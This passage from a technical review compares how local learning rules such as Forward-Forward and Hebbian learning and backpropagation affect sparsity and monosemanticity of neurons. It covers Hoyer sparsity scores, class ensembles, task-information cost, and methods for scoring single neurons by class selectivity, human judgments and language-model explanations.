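The results also needed correcting for image resolution, because the networks had trained on images 32 pixels wide but were then shown photographs at 224 pixels. In the study of evaluation resolution, Leutenegger found that at 224 pixels the untrained network scored 0.030 higher than the one trained with backpropagation, but that the difference disappeared at 32. At 32 pixels, the backpropagation network had about the same similarity after training as before.

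In *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (November 2026), Leutenegger traced the untrained network's remaining advantage to a normalization choice that left a response pattern common to all the images in the brain data. Removing that pattern cut the advantage from 0.030 to 0.005. Of 28 distinct analyses of the same data, five clearly favoured the untrained network, nine clearly favoured backpropagation, and 14 were inconclusive. When Leutenegger instead fitted a regression to predict the brain responses from the first layer, backpropagation scored higher than the untrained network and all three alternative rules. Backpropagation also scored higher than the untrained network when this regression was run on a second data set with eight people. So neither of the original findings now counts as evidence about local learning.

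### Checks that would have caught the faults

A test that takes minutes would have revealed the batch normalization defect. It involves running one image through the network alone, then in two different batches, and comparing the image's activations. In evaluation mode, they should agree to within rounding error. The defect matters even more for scoring neurons than for comparing networks with brains. If normalization still depends on the batch, a dog-detecting neuron may look silent in a batch containing only dogs, because the network subtracts the average response to dogs.

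Calculating $\lVert W_{\text{end}} - W_{\text{start}}\rVert / \lVert W_{\text{start}}\rVert$ for every layer and seed identifies layers that have not learned. A value of zero means the layer's neurons are untrained and provide no evidence about the learning rule. There is no threshold for how much movement is enough, but a difference as large as 2% versus 29% should at least prompt a closer look.

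A training run with the learning rate set to zero separates the effect of changing the weights from the effects of anything else that changes during training. The weights stay fixed in such a run, but batch normalization still updates its stored values, so any change in the scores must come from those updates. This test would settle Leutenegger's question about predictive coding.

Experimenters can also load the same starting weights into the code for each rule and compare the activations, and they should explain any difference before training begins. In the original study, backpropagation and predictive coding shared their starting weights, yet their average similarity to V1 before training was 0.102 and 0.093 respectively. This difference may be a sign of the defect, but the defect may not account for all of it, because predictive coding also refines its activations over ten steps before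 they are measured.

None of these checks would have exposed the dependence on image size or normalization, because the software worked as its author intended. To find it, the experimenter has to repeat the main comparison under other reasonable choices, such as rescaling each neuron's activations or changing the resolution of the test images, and report how often the ranking changes. It also helps to include a trivial baseline, such as the average brightness of each photograph, which in Leutenegger's data matched V1 as well as the best network did (0.054 against 0.053). For neuron scores, the experimenter could similarly check how many apparent concept detectors a measurement of brightness, contrast or colour could replace.

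## Measuring how sparse the activity is

Sparsity is one of the few internal differences between Forward-Forward networks and ordinary ones that researchers have measured directly. Sparse activity does not necessarily mean that neurons are monosemantic, although a layer in which ten neurons respond to a picture looks easier to read than one in which 500 do. The activity-penalty control described above also needs a measure of sparsity to determine when the two networks match.

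Tosato and colleagues use a score that Patrik Hoyer proposed in 2004. For a layer of $n$ neurons with activations $x$, it is

$$S(x) = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \lVert x\rVert_1 / \lVert x\rVert_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

where $\lVert x\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute activations and $\lVert x\rVert_2$ is the length of the activation vector. The score is 1 if a single neuron is active and 0 if all of them are equally active. If $k$ neurons have the same activation and the rest are silent, the ratio of the two norms is $\sqrt{k}$. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, ten equally active ones therefore give $(31.62 - 3.16)/30.62 \approx 0.93$, and 250 give $(31.62 - 15.81)/30.62 \approx 0.52$. A score of 0.5 may sound fairly sparse, but it can mean that a quarter of the layer is active.

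Doubling every activation leaves the score unchanged, so scores can be compared across networks with different activation scales. Faint background activity lowers the score. If ten neurons have an activation of 1 and the other 990 have 0.01 instead of 0, the score falls from 0.93 to 0.83, although the same ten neurons still stand out.

An untrained layer also scores above zero. With random weights centred on zero and no other inputs, about half the neurons receive a negative total and stay silent, and the ratio of the norms is about $\sqrt{n/\pi}$. For 1,000 ReLU neurons this gives a score of about 0.45, so learning isn't needed to explain a score near that value.

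### Images, neurons and dead units

Hoyer's score describes the response to one image. The share of images that a neuron responds to is closer to what people mean by selectivity. Averaged over all neurons, this share equals the average share of neurons active per image. In a table with a row for each image, a column for each neuron, and a 1 wherever the neuron responds, both averages equal the share of 1s in the whole table.

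Very different layers can still have the same averages. Suppose each image activates ten of a layer's 1,000 neurons equally. In one layer, the active neurons change from image to image, and each neuron responds to 1% of the images. In another, the same ten neurons respond to every image and the other 990 never respond. Both layers have a Hoyer score of 0.93, but the second contains no selective neurons.

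Dead neurons, which never respond to any image, can produce a high score by themselves. A layer with 900 dead neurons and 100 that respond equally to every image scores 0.71, but it scores 0 without the dead neurons. It is therefore worth calculating the score with and without them, and plotting the share of images to which each neuron responds.

Designers can also set how often each neuron is active. In *Learning Sparse, Distributed Representations using the Hebbian Principle*, Wadhwa and Madhow (2016) gave every neuron a threshold that rises when the neuron has been active too often and falls when it has been active too rarely. They usually aimed for each neuron to be active on 20% of inputs. This method makes neurons sparse whatever they represent, so their sparsity is not evidence about Hebbian learning. Wadhwa and Madhow also cite earlier work that found sparse codes in the middle layers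 of deep networks trained with backpropagation, which suggests that backpropagation does not always produce dense activity.

### The same network trained three ways

The most informative experiment on sparsity is by Tosato and colleagues. They trained a network with three fully connected layers in three ways: with Forward-Forward, with backpropagation on the Forward-Forward objective, and with backpropagation on cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. Each layer had 1,000 neurons for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and 3,072 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They ran each combination of training method and data set ten times with different starting weights, and averaged the sparsity scores over the test images that each network classified correctly.

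| Training | Measure | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-Forward | Accuracy | 94.0% | 84.9% | 71.6% | 48.4% |
| | Sparsity, layer 1 | 0.922 | 0.850 | 0.830 | 0.770 |
| | Sparsity, layer 2 | 0.813 | 0.605 | 0.706 | 0.728 |
| | Sparsity, layer 3 | 0.618 | 0.628 | 0.489 | 0.566 |
| Backpropagation on goodness | Accuracy | 96.9% | 87.7% | 79.9% | 52.1% |
| | Sparsity, layer 1 | 0.895 | 0.810 | 0.783 | 0.753 |
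| | Sparsity, layer 2 | 0.747 | 0.851 | 0.950 | 0.932 |
| | Sparsity, layer 3 | 0.131 | 0.065 | 0.133 | 0.135 |
| Backpropagation on cross-entropy | Accuracy | 98.2% | 89.2% | 79.3% | 56.4% |
| | Sparsity, layer 1 | 0.315 | 0.352 | 0.470 | 0.478 |
| | Sparsity, layer 2 | 0.193 | 0.241 | 0.524 | 0.300 |
| | Sparsity, layer 3 | 0.225 | 0.248 | 0.232 | 0.164 |

Comparing Forward-Forward only with ordinary backpropagation would overstate the support for local learning, because part of the gap comes from the backpropagation network becoming denser. On MNIST, the first-layer sparsity score is 0.922 under Forward-Forward, equivalent to about 11 equally active neurons out of 1,000, and 0.315 under backpropagation on cross-entropy, equivalent to about 480. Random weights would be expected to score 0.45, so backpropagation appears to have activated more neurons, while Forward-Forward silenced most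 of them.

Most of this difference comes from the objective rather than from locality. Backpropagation on goodness passes errors through the whole network, yet its first-layer score on MNIST is 0.895. Switching backpropagation to the goodness objective accounts for 0.580 of the 0.607 gap between the other two networks, and the local rule accounts for the remaining 0.027. The switch accounts for 92% of the first-layer gap on Fashion-MNIST, 87% on SVHN and 94% on CIFAR-10. "Objective" here includes more than the loss, because the two goodness networks, unlike the cross-entropy network, also receive a label in the image, and some of their examples are incorrectly labelled.

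The learning rule does affect sparsity in the deeper layers, but the direction of the effect differs between layers. In the second layer on CIFAR-10, backpropagation on goodness gives 0.932 and Forward-Forward gives 0.728, so the network trained with a global error signal is sparser. In the third layer the order reverses, and backpropagation on goodness falls to 0.135. A study that measured only one layer could therefore have found either rule sparser. Layer-by-layer training seems to keep some sparsity at every depth, whereas global training on the same objective concentrates it in the early layers.

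Differences in training settings limit what we can conclude from these numbers. On MNIST, Forward-Forward ran for 1,200 passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.01, backpropagation on goodness for 300 passes at 0.0001, and backpropagation on cross-entropy for 80 passes at 0.0001. Tosato and colleagues reasonably chose the settings to get sufficient accuracy from each network, but a learning rate 100 times higher could easily produce a first-layer difference of 0.027. Some of the ordinary networks were also unstable. On SVHN, the standard deviation was 14.5 points for their accuracy and 0.212 for their second-layer sparsity.

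An appendix variant compares the two goodness networks more cleanly. Tosato and colleagues measured goodness by the sum of the activations instead of the length of the activation vector, and trained both networks for 300 passes at the same learning rate. The backpropagation network then had the sparser first layer, at 0.944 against 0.887 for Forward-Forward on MNIST and 0.921 against 0.830 on Fashion-MNIST. The sparsity of its third layer on MNIST also rose from 0.131 to 0.441. Forward-Forward's small first-layer advantage therefore disappears under a slightly different objective and equal settings, and I expect it to be fragile in other experiments too.

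Networks with similar sparsity can still represent images differently. Tosato and colleagues also calculated the distance correlation between layers, which is high when images that produce similar activity in one layer also do so in the other. In the first layer on CIFAR-10, the two backpropagation networks have the highest correlation (0.86), even though only one is sparse. Forward-Forward and backpropagation on goodness have almost the same sparsity in that layer, but their correlation is only 0.64. In the second layer, however, these two are the most similar pair on all four data sets.

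### Groups of neurons that respond to a class

Tosato and colleagues argue that the sparse activity is organized by class. They call a set of neurons that responds consistently to one class an ensemble, by analogy with groups of neurons in the cortex. Let $\bar{x}_{j,c}$ be the average activation of neuron $j$ for images of class $c$. The neuron belongs to the ensemble for that class if

$$\bar{x}_{j,c} > 2 \cdot \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i \neq j} \bar{x}_{i,c}$$

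To belong to a class's ensemble, a neuron must be more than twice as active for that class as the other neurons are on average. The ensembles are often small. In the first layer on MNIST, they contain 3.7% of the neurons under Forward-Forward and 8.6% under backpropagation on goodness. On CIFAR-10, the figures are 16.1% and 13.3%.

This criterion compares a neuron with its neighbours but never with its own response to other classes. A neuron with an average activation of 1 for every class, in a layer where the others average 0.1, would belong to all ten ensembles. Tosato and colleagues shuffled the activations 200 times and found that only about 500 of the roughly 457,000 ensemble memberships had a p-value above 0.05. This significance test does not solve the problem, because it shows that the neurons are reliably more active than their neighbours, which would also be true of an always-active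 neuron.

This has probably happened in at least one layer. In the third Forward-Forward layer on MNIST, which is moderately sparse, the ensembles contain just 1.4% of the neurons, the smallest share in the study. Tosato and colleagues note that the few active neurons in that layer don't help distinguish the digits, so the layer seems to contain almost no information about the classes.

The first layer on MNIST also passes a stricter test, because its ten ensembles share no neurons. About 37% of the neurons belong to exactly one digit's ensemble and the rest belong to none. The ensembles must overlap on CIFAR-10, where ten ensembles of 16.1% add up to 161% of the layer, so the average neuron belongs to 1.6 of them. In the second layer the total is 212%. The one-class neurons on MNIST therefore do not carry over to photographs, at least under this criterion.

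On Fashion-MNIST, the ensembles for pullovers, coats and shirts share neurons, perhaps because these neurons respond to sleeves or to the general shape of a top. A neuron that responds to sleeves would be monosemantic even though it belongs to three ensembles, but counting shared neurons cannot distinguish it from a neuron that responds to two unrelated things.

### Classes left out of training

Another experiment tested whether ensembles form for classes the network has never seen. Tosato and colleagues trained Forward-Forward networks on Fashion-MNIST ten times, leaving out a different class each time, and showed them the missing class. An ensemble for the missing class appeared in all ten cases. Its neurons were less active than those in the ensembles for familiar classes, and it often shared neurons with the ensembles for similar classes.

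This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any group of images that makes some neurons more than twice as active as the average will produce an ensemble, and in a sparse layer that is nearly guaranteed. Tosato and colleagues got a more useful result by training simple classifiers on the networks' activations. For Forward-Forward, the classifiers identified the missing class with about 80% accuracy on average, ranging from 50.8% to 92.0% depending on the class. For ordinary backpropagation, the average was about 88%, and accuracy was higher on all ten classes. So the dense representations carried more usable information about unfamiliar classes than the sparse ones.

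The images in this test had no label pixels, yet the classifiers reached 85.2% across all classes with Forward-Forward. This shows that the pictures themselves drive much of the activity, but not that the non-overlapping ensembles on MNIST would remain without labels.

### Sparse backpropagation with an activity penalty

Tosato and colleagues also tried the activity-penalty control on the cross-entropy network, with a penalty weight of $2.5\times 10^{-6}$. The three layers then scored 0.971, 0.802 and 0.813 on MNIST, and 0.955, 0.787 and 0.781 on Fashion-MNIST. Five of these six scores are higher than Forward-Forward's. An activity penalty can evidently produce sparse activity without local learning, though Tosato and colleagues don't report how much the penalty lowered accuracy.

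The penalized network was also sparse, but every pair of MNIST classes shared some first-layer neurons, however different the digits looked, whereas the Forward-Forward ensembles were entirely separate. This is the best evidence in the study that Forward-Forward does more than make activity sparse.

The difference in overlap has two other possible explanations. It could involve very few neurons, because a single neuron active for every digit would make every pair of ensembles overlap. The separate ensembles could also come from the label pixels, because of the networks compared, only the Forward-Forward network had labels in its input. The comparison leaves out the network trained by backpropagation on goodness, which had the labels but no local rule. If its ensembles were separate too, the learning rule could not be the reason.

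### How the neurons become silent

A neuron's total input includes a bias, a constant that makes the neuron easier or harder to activate. A ReLU neuron outputs zero if its bias is strongly negative or if its negative weights outweigh its positive ones. Tosato and colleagues found that the two goodness networks reach similar sparsity through different mechanisms.

In the second layer on MNIST, 69% of the weights in the Forward-Forward network are positive, which by itself would make the neurons very active. But the average bias is −1.66, so the neurons respond only if they receive a lot of input. In the network trained with backpropagation on goodness, the average bias is close to zero (−0.017), and the neurons fall into two groups, one with mostly positive weights and one with mostly negative weights. The network trained with ordinary backpropagation has balanced weights and biases near zero.

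These figures come from one training run per network, and Forward-Forward's higher learning rate on MNIST could have pushed its biases further. The difference persists on SVHN and CIFAR-10, where the learning rates were equal, although Forward-Forward still ran five times as many passes. The learning rule therefore seems to affect how first-layer sparsity arises more than how much of it there is. This could matter to an auditor who reads the weights, because several different combinations of inputs might activate a neuron with mostly positive weights and a high threshold. Nobody has tested whether such neurons are easier or harder to understand.

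### Why the goodness objective might favour sparsity

*A theory for the sparsity emerged in the Forward Forward algorithm* (Yang, 2023), a short group report, gives an early mathematical account of why the activity becomes sparse. Its theorems describe how one training step changes the response to one image.

For example, if two neurons have activations of 4 and 1 and a training step subtracts 0.5 from both, the sum of the activations falls by 20% but the length of the activation vector falls by only 14%. The ratio $\lVert x\rVert_1/\lVert x\rVert_2$ goes down, so the response has become sparser: the weaker neuron lost half its activation and the stronger one lost an eighth. Adding 0.5 to both neurons would make the response less sparse.

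Lowering goodness reduces each active neuron's response to image $i$ by an amount that depends roughly on how strongly that neuron responds to the other images in the batch, with similar images counting more. If those other responses are spread more evenly across neurons than the response to image $i$, the weaker neurons lose a larger share of their activity and the response becomes sparser. Yang found that 59,993 of the 60,000 MNIST training images met this condition in an untrained layer of 128 neurons.

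But Forward-Forward also raises goodness for positive images, and raising it reverses the effect. Yang's second theorem covers both changes together. Let $h_i$ be the layer's response to image $i$. A small step makes this response sparser if

$$\lVert h_i\rVert_2\,(A_+ - A_-) < \lVert h_i\rVert_1\,(B_+ - B_-)$$

Here $A_+$ adds up how strongly the positive images activate the neurons that respond to image $i$, again weighted by similarity. $B_+$ counts only the part of that activity in the same direction as $h_i$. $A_-$ and $B_-$ are the same quantities for negative images. The left side tracks the change in the sum of the activations, and the right side tracks the change in their length.

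Images don't necessarily meet this condition. In Yang's test with a single layer of 2,000 neurons on MNIST, activity became sparser for more than half the images, both positive and negative, at most training steps. The theorem predicted this trend but not the exact proportion. Average sparsity may not rise even when activity becomes sparser for most images, because a few large decreases in sparsity could cancel many small increases.

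The proof assumes an extremely wide ReLU layer, a learning rate that shrinks as the width grows, inputs of unit length, starting weights drawn from a normal distribution, and independence among the inputs and weights. It also assumes that no neuron's total input is exactly zero. The layer has no biases, which is a limitation because large negative biases seem to silence the neurons in Tosato and colleagues' Forward-Forward networks.

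The more important restriction for the question of local learning is that the theorem covers only a single layer. With one layer, no errors pass between layers, so Forward-Forward and backpropagation make identical updates when they use the same goodness objective. If Yang's account is right, sparsity results from the objective, and the account gives no reason to credit the local rule.

### Hebbian learning and task-information cost

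A related question is how economical a Hebbian network's representation is. The Hebbian study on video clips mentioned earlier, *Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints* (July 2026), compared a Hebbian rule with backpropagation and with target propagation, which gives each layer a target activity and trains it locally to approach that target. The clips came from AVE (28 classes), Kinetics-Sounds (30 classes) and VGGSound100 (100 classes). The networks had either one or five hidden layers and were trained on features from two large pretrained models rather than on raw video and sound.

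After training, the researchers froze each network and attached a noisy bottleneck $Z$ to its last hidden layer $H$. The bottleneck learned to predict the class $Y$ while paying a penalty for every bit of information it kept about $H$. They then calculated the task-information cost,

$$\text{CTI} = \frac{I(Z;H)}{I(Z;Y)}$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. A cost of 20 means that the bottleneck keeps 20 units of information about the hidden layer for each unit that it provides about the class. Lower values mean less excess information.

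| Learning rule | Hidden layers | AVE | Kinetics-Sounds | VGGSound100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hebbian | 1 | 21 | 12 | 21 |
| | 5 | 22 | 23 | 21 |
| Target propagation | 1 | 210 | 172 | 100 |
| | 5 | 161 | 89 | 101 |
| Backpropagation | 1 | 214 | 19 | 25 |
| | 5 | 344 | 202 | 189 |
| Backpropagation, nonnegative weights | 1 | 22 | 18 | 18 |
| | 5 | failed to learn | failed to learn | failed to learn |

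On average, the cost was 5.4 times as high for backpropagation as for the Hebbian rule, and 6.7 times as high for target propagation. The reported p-value is the lowest possible with 30 matched pairs, so the Hebbian network must have had the lower cost in every pair. Its accuracy was similar overall. With five layers, it classified 58.9% of AVE clips correctly, compared with 54.2% for backpropagation, but it was slightly less accurate on the other two data sets.

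Target propagation is also a local method, so its high cost is evidence against locality as the explanation. The last rows of the table are stronger evidence, because backpropagation reached a similar cost in networks with one hidden layer when it was restricted to non-negative weights, as the Hebbian rule in this study is. With five hidden layers, the restricted backpropagation could not learn at all, so the Hebbian rule has a practical advantage in deeper networks. The restricted networks also shared other features, such as normalized inputs and activations rescaled to between 0 and 1, so the weight restriction may not be the whole explanation.

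The result also depends on the input. In a control experiment with raw MNIST pixels, the cost was 9.3 for backpropagation, 9.4 for target propagation, 12.1 for the Hebbian rule and 17.0 for backpropagation with nonnegative weights. Neither Hebbian learning nor the use of nonnegative weights therefore always gives a low cost.

All the networks in the table had about 90% of their weights set to zero, but this doesn't guarantee sparse activity, because a neuron with only ten incoming connections can still respond to every image. The sparse weights also don't explain the low cost, since a network trained with an older form of Oja's rule had a cost of 20.0 on VGGSound100 with all its connections in place.

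Earlier work from the same group found that networks with equally sparse weights can also learn different things. In *Guiding Sparse Neural Networks with Neurobiological Principles to Elicit Biologically Plausible Representations*, Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch (2026) trained networks on MNIST without negative weights. About 90% of the weights ended at zero under both their own Hebbian rule and backpropagation, but only about 67% did under a different Hebbian-type rule. Backpropagation strengthened connections at the edges of the digits, where one digit differs from another, while their own Hebbian rule strengthened connections at the central strokes that many versions of a digit share.

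Task-information cost cannot be used to tell whether individual neurons are monosemantic. The bottleneck receives the hidden activations $h$ through linear weights $V$. Rotating the activations to $Rh$ and changing the weights to $VR^{\mathsf T}$ gives the same output, because $VR^{\mathsf T}Rh = Vh$. A layer with one feature per neuron can therefore have the same cost as a rotated layer that mixes the features. *Constrained Hebbian Learning* leaves the question of whether its low-cost representations are more selective or interpretable to future work.

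### A sparse neuron with two meanings

A layer full of polysemantic neurons can still have perfect sparsity scores. Suppose there are 2,000 unrelated, equally common concepts, and every image contains ten of them. Each neuron in a layer of 1,000 responds to its own two concepts, such as zebras and keyboards for one neuron and bridges and spoons for another. Images that contain both of a neuron's concepts are rare, so this example ignores them.

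Ten neurons are then active for each image, which gives a Hoyer score of about 0.93. Each neuron responds to 1% of the images, so none are dead. A layer of the same size would score the same on every measure of sparsity above in a world with only 1,000 concepts, where every neuron has one concept to itself. But every neuron in the first layer has two meanings. To tell the two layers apart, someone has to look at which images activate each neuron.

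A neuron can also be monosemantic without being sparse. Six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes are animals, so a perfect animal detector would respond to 60% of the images. An activity penalty would discourage such a neuron, and a ranking by sparsity would put it near the bottom.

Sparsity limits how many common concepts a neuron can cover. If a neuron responds to a share $p$ of the images, and each concept appears in a share $q$ with no overlap, the neuron can respond reliably to at most $p/q$ concepts. Each digit makes up about 10% of MNIST, so a neuron that is active for 10% of the images can fully cover only one digit. With 1,000 equally common classes, an equally active neuron could cover 100. Sparse neurons in a ten-class network may therefore look monosemantic largely because there are so few classes for them to mix.

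## Scoring single neurons for one meaning

Whether a neuron appears monosemantic depends heavily on which images researchers inspect. They often inspect only the ten or twenty that activate it most strongly, because these are easy to collect and tend to share an obvious theme. But a neuron may respond to thousands of images, and the top few can be quite unlike the rest.

A fairer test starts with neurons picked at random from each layer, with dead neurons counted separately. The scorer passes a large set of test images through the network, sorts the images that activate each neuron into bands by strength of activation, and samples equally from every band. The scorer also adds some images that don't activate the neuron. A person or a program then proposes a meaning for the neuron from half of the sample, and the neuron's score is how well that meaning predicts its activity on the other half.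 The scorer repeats this for random directions in the same layer and for neurons in the untrained copy of the network.

Scoring 100 neurons per layer is usually enough, because the standard error of a network's estimated share of monosemantic neurons is then at most 5 percentage points.

In a convolutional network, each filter produces an activation at every position in the image, so the scorer has to combine these into one number. Averaging favours patterns that cover the whole picture, such as grass, while taking the maximum favours small objects. Either is acceptable if the scorer uses the same method for every network.

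### A neuron with misleading top images

Imagine a test set of 50,000 photographs in 1,000 classes, with 50 images per class. One class is lighthouses and two are kinds of piano. A neuron responds to 500 of the photographs:

| Activation | Images | Lighthouses | Pianos | Other things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 (average 9) | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 to 8 (average 6) | 130 | 30 | 90 | 10 |
| 0 to 4 (average 1) | 350 | 0 | 10 | 340 |

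Only 50 of the 500 images that activate this neuron show lighthouses, but anyone who looked only at the top 20 would call it a lighthouse detector. If every image has the average activation for its band, lighthouses account for 27% of the neuron's total activation and pianos for 42%. Drawing ten images from each band would show that the label is incomplete, because "lighthouse" would fit all ten from the top band, two or three from the middle one and none from the bottom one.

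The weak responses to the 340 miscellaneous images may be harmless, because the next layer might not respond to activations below 4. The pianos are a more serious problem because they activate the neuron about as strongly as many of the lighthouses do, so the next layer can't distinguish the two from this neuron alone.

### Class selectivity

The cheapest score needs only the class labels. Let $\mu_{\max}$ be the neuron's average activation for its favourite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ its average for all other images. A common index is

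$$s = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

which is 1 if the neuron responds to a single class and 0 if it has no preference.

The neuron in the example averages 7.2 for lighthouses and 0.019 for everything else, so its selectivity is 0.995. Pianos barely affect the result because the index averages them with nearly 1,000 classes that barely activate the neuron. Listing every class with a high average would be more informative, because it would show that pianos average 5.5.

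The index also gives low scores to neurons with a single meaning that cuts across classes. A perfect stripe detector would score close to zero if stripes were equally common in every class. This can bias comparisons between learning rules, because neurons trained with the class label at every layer could easily score higher for that reason alone.

### Similarity among the top images

Another approach is to measure how much the images that most activate a neuron resemble each other. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) took each neuron's top five images and calculated their average pairwise similarity. They tried three measures of similarity: average colour, class label, and LPIPS, a perceptual measure that compares the activations two images produce in a separate, pretrained image network.

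This kind of score can detect a neuron with two equally strong meanings. If the top 20 images are ten cats and ten cars, only 90 of the 190 possible pairs (47%) show the same thing. The score misses the neuron in the example above because that neuron's top 20 images are all lighthouses.

Klindt and colleagues checked the perceptual similarity measure against people's judgments of neurons in ResNet50, an image network. They had a program choose which of two images belonged with a neuron's top images and compared its choices with those of human participants. Agreement reached at most 0.71, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The measure matched human judgment well only in the earlier layers, so they limited the rest of their analysis of artificial networks to an early layer.

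They also made the task harder by using images closer to the middle of a neuron's activation range. The program's accuracy fell, as one would expect if a neuron's strongest responses are also its most coherent.

The choice of similarity measure could bias a comparison between learning rules. LPIPS relies on networks trained with backpropagation. If local rules produce different kinds of features, LPIPS might give them lower coherence scores just because its networks did not learn them. Using a simple measure such as colour alongside LPIPS, and having people check some of the neurons, would help detect this bias.

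Klindt and colleagues also tested whether adding two neurons together gives a clearer result than either one alone. With $I(a)$ for the similarity score of neuron $a$, they define

$$\text{Synergy}(a,b) = I(a+b) - \max\big(I(a),\, I(b)\big)$$

after putting the two neurons' activations on the same scale. Most pairs had negative synergy, but a good fraction had positive synergy. Positive synergy is what one would expect from two neurons that each carry a rotated mixture of two features. In the two-neuron example at the beginning, adding $a_1$ and $a_2$ recovers $f_1$ exactly. If a local rule aligns features with neurons, fewer pairs should have positive synergy than under backpropagation. This would be a useful test because it doesn't require anyone to name the features.

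### Asking people

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, recruited 481 people for three online experiments. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron and nine that activated it weakly, and had to pick which of two further images belonged with the strongly activating set. Guessing would be right half the time.

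In the better-controlled of the two experiments on ResNet50, participants answered correctly in 76.2% of trials with neurons. If people always answer correctly when they recognize the pattern and guess otherwise, they recognized it in about 52% of these trials.

The additional control addressed a flaw in earlier tests of this kind. If the weakly activating images are all of monkeys, a participant can rule out a monkey picture without knowing what the neuron detects. Colin and colleagues therefore matched the weakly activating images to the classes of the strongly activating ones, or to related classes where there was no exact match. They describe the matching as only partly successful. A test on CIFAR-10 would need this control even more, because with only ten classes, participants could solve many trials by recognizing the class.

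A neuron with two clear meanings can still pass the test. Colin and colleagues drew the nine strongly activating images at random from a neuron's top 150. For the neuron in the example, the nine would include about three lighthouses and five or six pianos. A participant who saw a piano next to an unrelated picture would easily choose the piano. The test therefore measures how recognizable the neuron's images are, which is not quite the same as whether they share one meaning. Asking participants to sort the nine images into groups would test that more directly.

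The experiments also show how scoring only neurons can mislead. Colin and colleagues compared neurons with dictionary elements. Each element is a direction that combines several neurons, and an algorithm finds these directions from the layer's activations.

| Network | Neurons | Dictionary elements |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The two networks don't differ significantly on neurons, but ResNet50 is clearly ahead on dictionary elements. Colin and colleagues attribute this to greater superposition in ResNet50, whose dictionary elements are spread over more neurons. A local rule could likewise make a layer's features clearer without making its neurons clearer, or the reverse.

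Each experiment covered 80 neurons and 80 dictionary elements, and participants received $2.75 each, or about $1,300 in total. This is cheap enough to check a sample of neurons from each network, but the cost would add up quickly over several learning rules, layers and random seeds.

### Explanations from language models

Language models can automate much of this work. One model writes captions for the images that activate a neuron, then proposes an explanation such as "lighthouses on a coast", and a second model judges whether the explanation fits each caption. Unlike class selectivity, this method isn't limited to a fixed list of concepts. But it works only if the captions mention whatever the neuron detects. If they leave out a particular curve or a faint texture, a neuron that responds to it could appear meaningless.

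The result also depends on which images the explanation has to fit. In the example, "lighthouse" fits all of the top 20 images but only 10% of all the images that activate the neuron. A vague explanation such as "a large man-made object" would fit both the lighthouses and the pianos, but also many images that don't activate the neuron.

Vague explanations score lower if they are also tested on silent images. One such score averages the share of active images that the explanation fits and the share of silent images that it does not fit. An explanation with no predictive value scores 0.5. "Lighthouse" would score about $(0.10 + 1.00)/2 = 0.55$, which is appropriately low because it explains little of the neuron's behaviour.

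### Random directions and untrained networks

A high score may be due to the layer as a whole rather than to individual neurons. A layer that mainly separates ten classes will place images of the same class close together, so the top ten images for even a random direction may all be dogs.

To test this, the scorer can standardize each neuron's activation to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then add the activations with random weights. The images with the highest totals are the top images for that direction. Without standardization, a few very active neurons could dominate the result. In very sparse layers, standardization can instead let rarely active neurons dominate, because their standardized activations are very high when they do respond. The top images along a random direction may then come from one or two such neurons, which is another reason to sample images from the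 whole range.

Suppose that 70% of neurons and 60% of random directions seem monosemantic in a Forward-Forward layer, compared with 50% and 20% in a backpropagation layer. The Forward-Forward neurons score higher, but most of that score comes from how the whole layer groups images. The backpropagation neurons outscore random directions by 30 points, compared with 10 for the Forward-Forward neurons, so backpropagation has aligned features with neurons more closely. Someone who only wants readable neurons might still prefer the Forward-Forward layer, but its scores don't show that local learning has given each feature its own neuron.

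Testing an untrained network helps avoid a similar mistake. Klindt and colleagues found that directions obtained by clustering activations had more coherent top images than single neurons did, even before training. Differences between directions and neurons therefore aren't necessarily a result of learning, and the same could be true of differences between learning rules.

### Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward

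The most direct claim of monosemantic neurons under a local rule comes from Tang and colleagues, who developed a variant called Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward. For their interpretability experiment, they trained a small three-layer network, which they call a module, on top of CLIP instead of training an image classifier from raw pictures. CLIP is a pretrained model that matches images with text and represents each image as a list of numbers called an embedding.

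They begin by sorting the images into broad categories. The data set STL-10 already has ten classes, and they combine ImageNet's 1,000 classes into about 300 groups. They then divide each layer's neurons equally among the categories. During training, an embedding $x$ from category $c$ passes only through that category's neurons:

$$h_c^{(1)} = \text{ReLU}\big(W_c^{(1)} x\big), \qquad h_c^{(l)} = \text{ReLU}\big(W_c^{(l)} h_c^{(l-1)}\big)$$

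The groups share no weights, so the module is really a collection of small separate networks, ten for STL-10 and about 300 for ImageNet.

Each training example is the sum of two image embeddings, which come from the same category in a positive example and from different categories in a negative one. The group for dogs, for instance, learns to respond strongly to two dogs and weakly to a dog combined with a truck. Each layer's goodness is the mean squared activation of the group's neurons. Each layer is trained separately with the threshold loss described earlier, using one threshold for positive examples and another for negative ones.

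Tang and colleagues argue that the neurons in a group never encounter other categories and so must learn distinctions within their own, such as between dog breeds. But the negative examples contain images from other categories. A neuron that detected dogs of any breed would also do well on the objective, because it would respond more to two dogs than to a dog and a truck.

For each neuron, they kept the 20 evaluation images that it responded to most strongly. They then calculated how similar these images' CLIP embeddings were and selected the 20 neurons in each layer whose images were most similar. GPT-5.4-mini captioned each neuron's images and explained in one sentence what they had in common. Finally, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash each judged whether the explanation applied to each caption.

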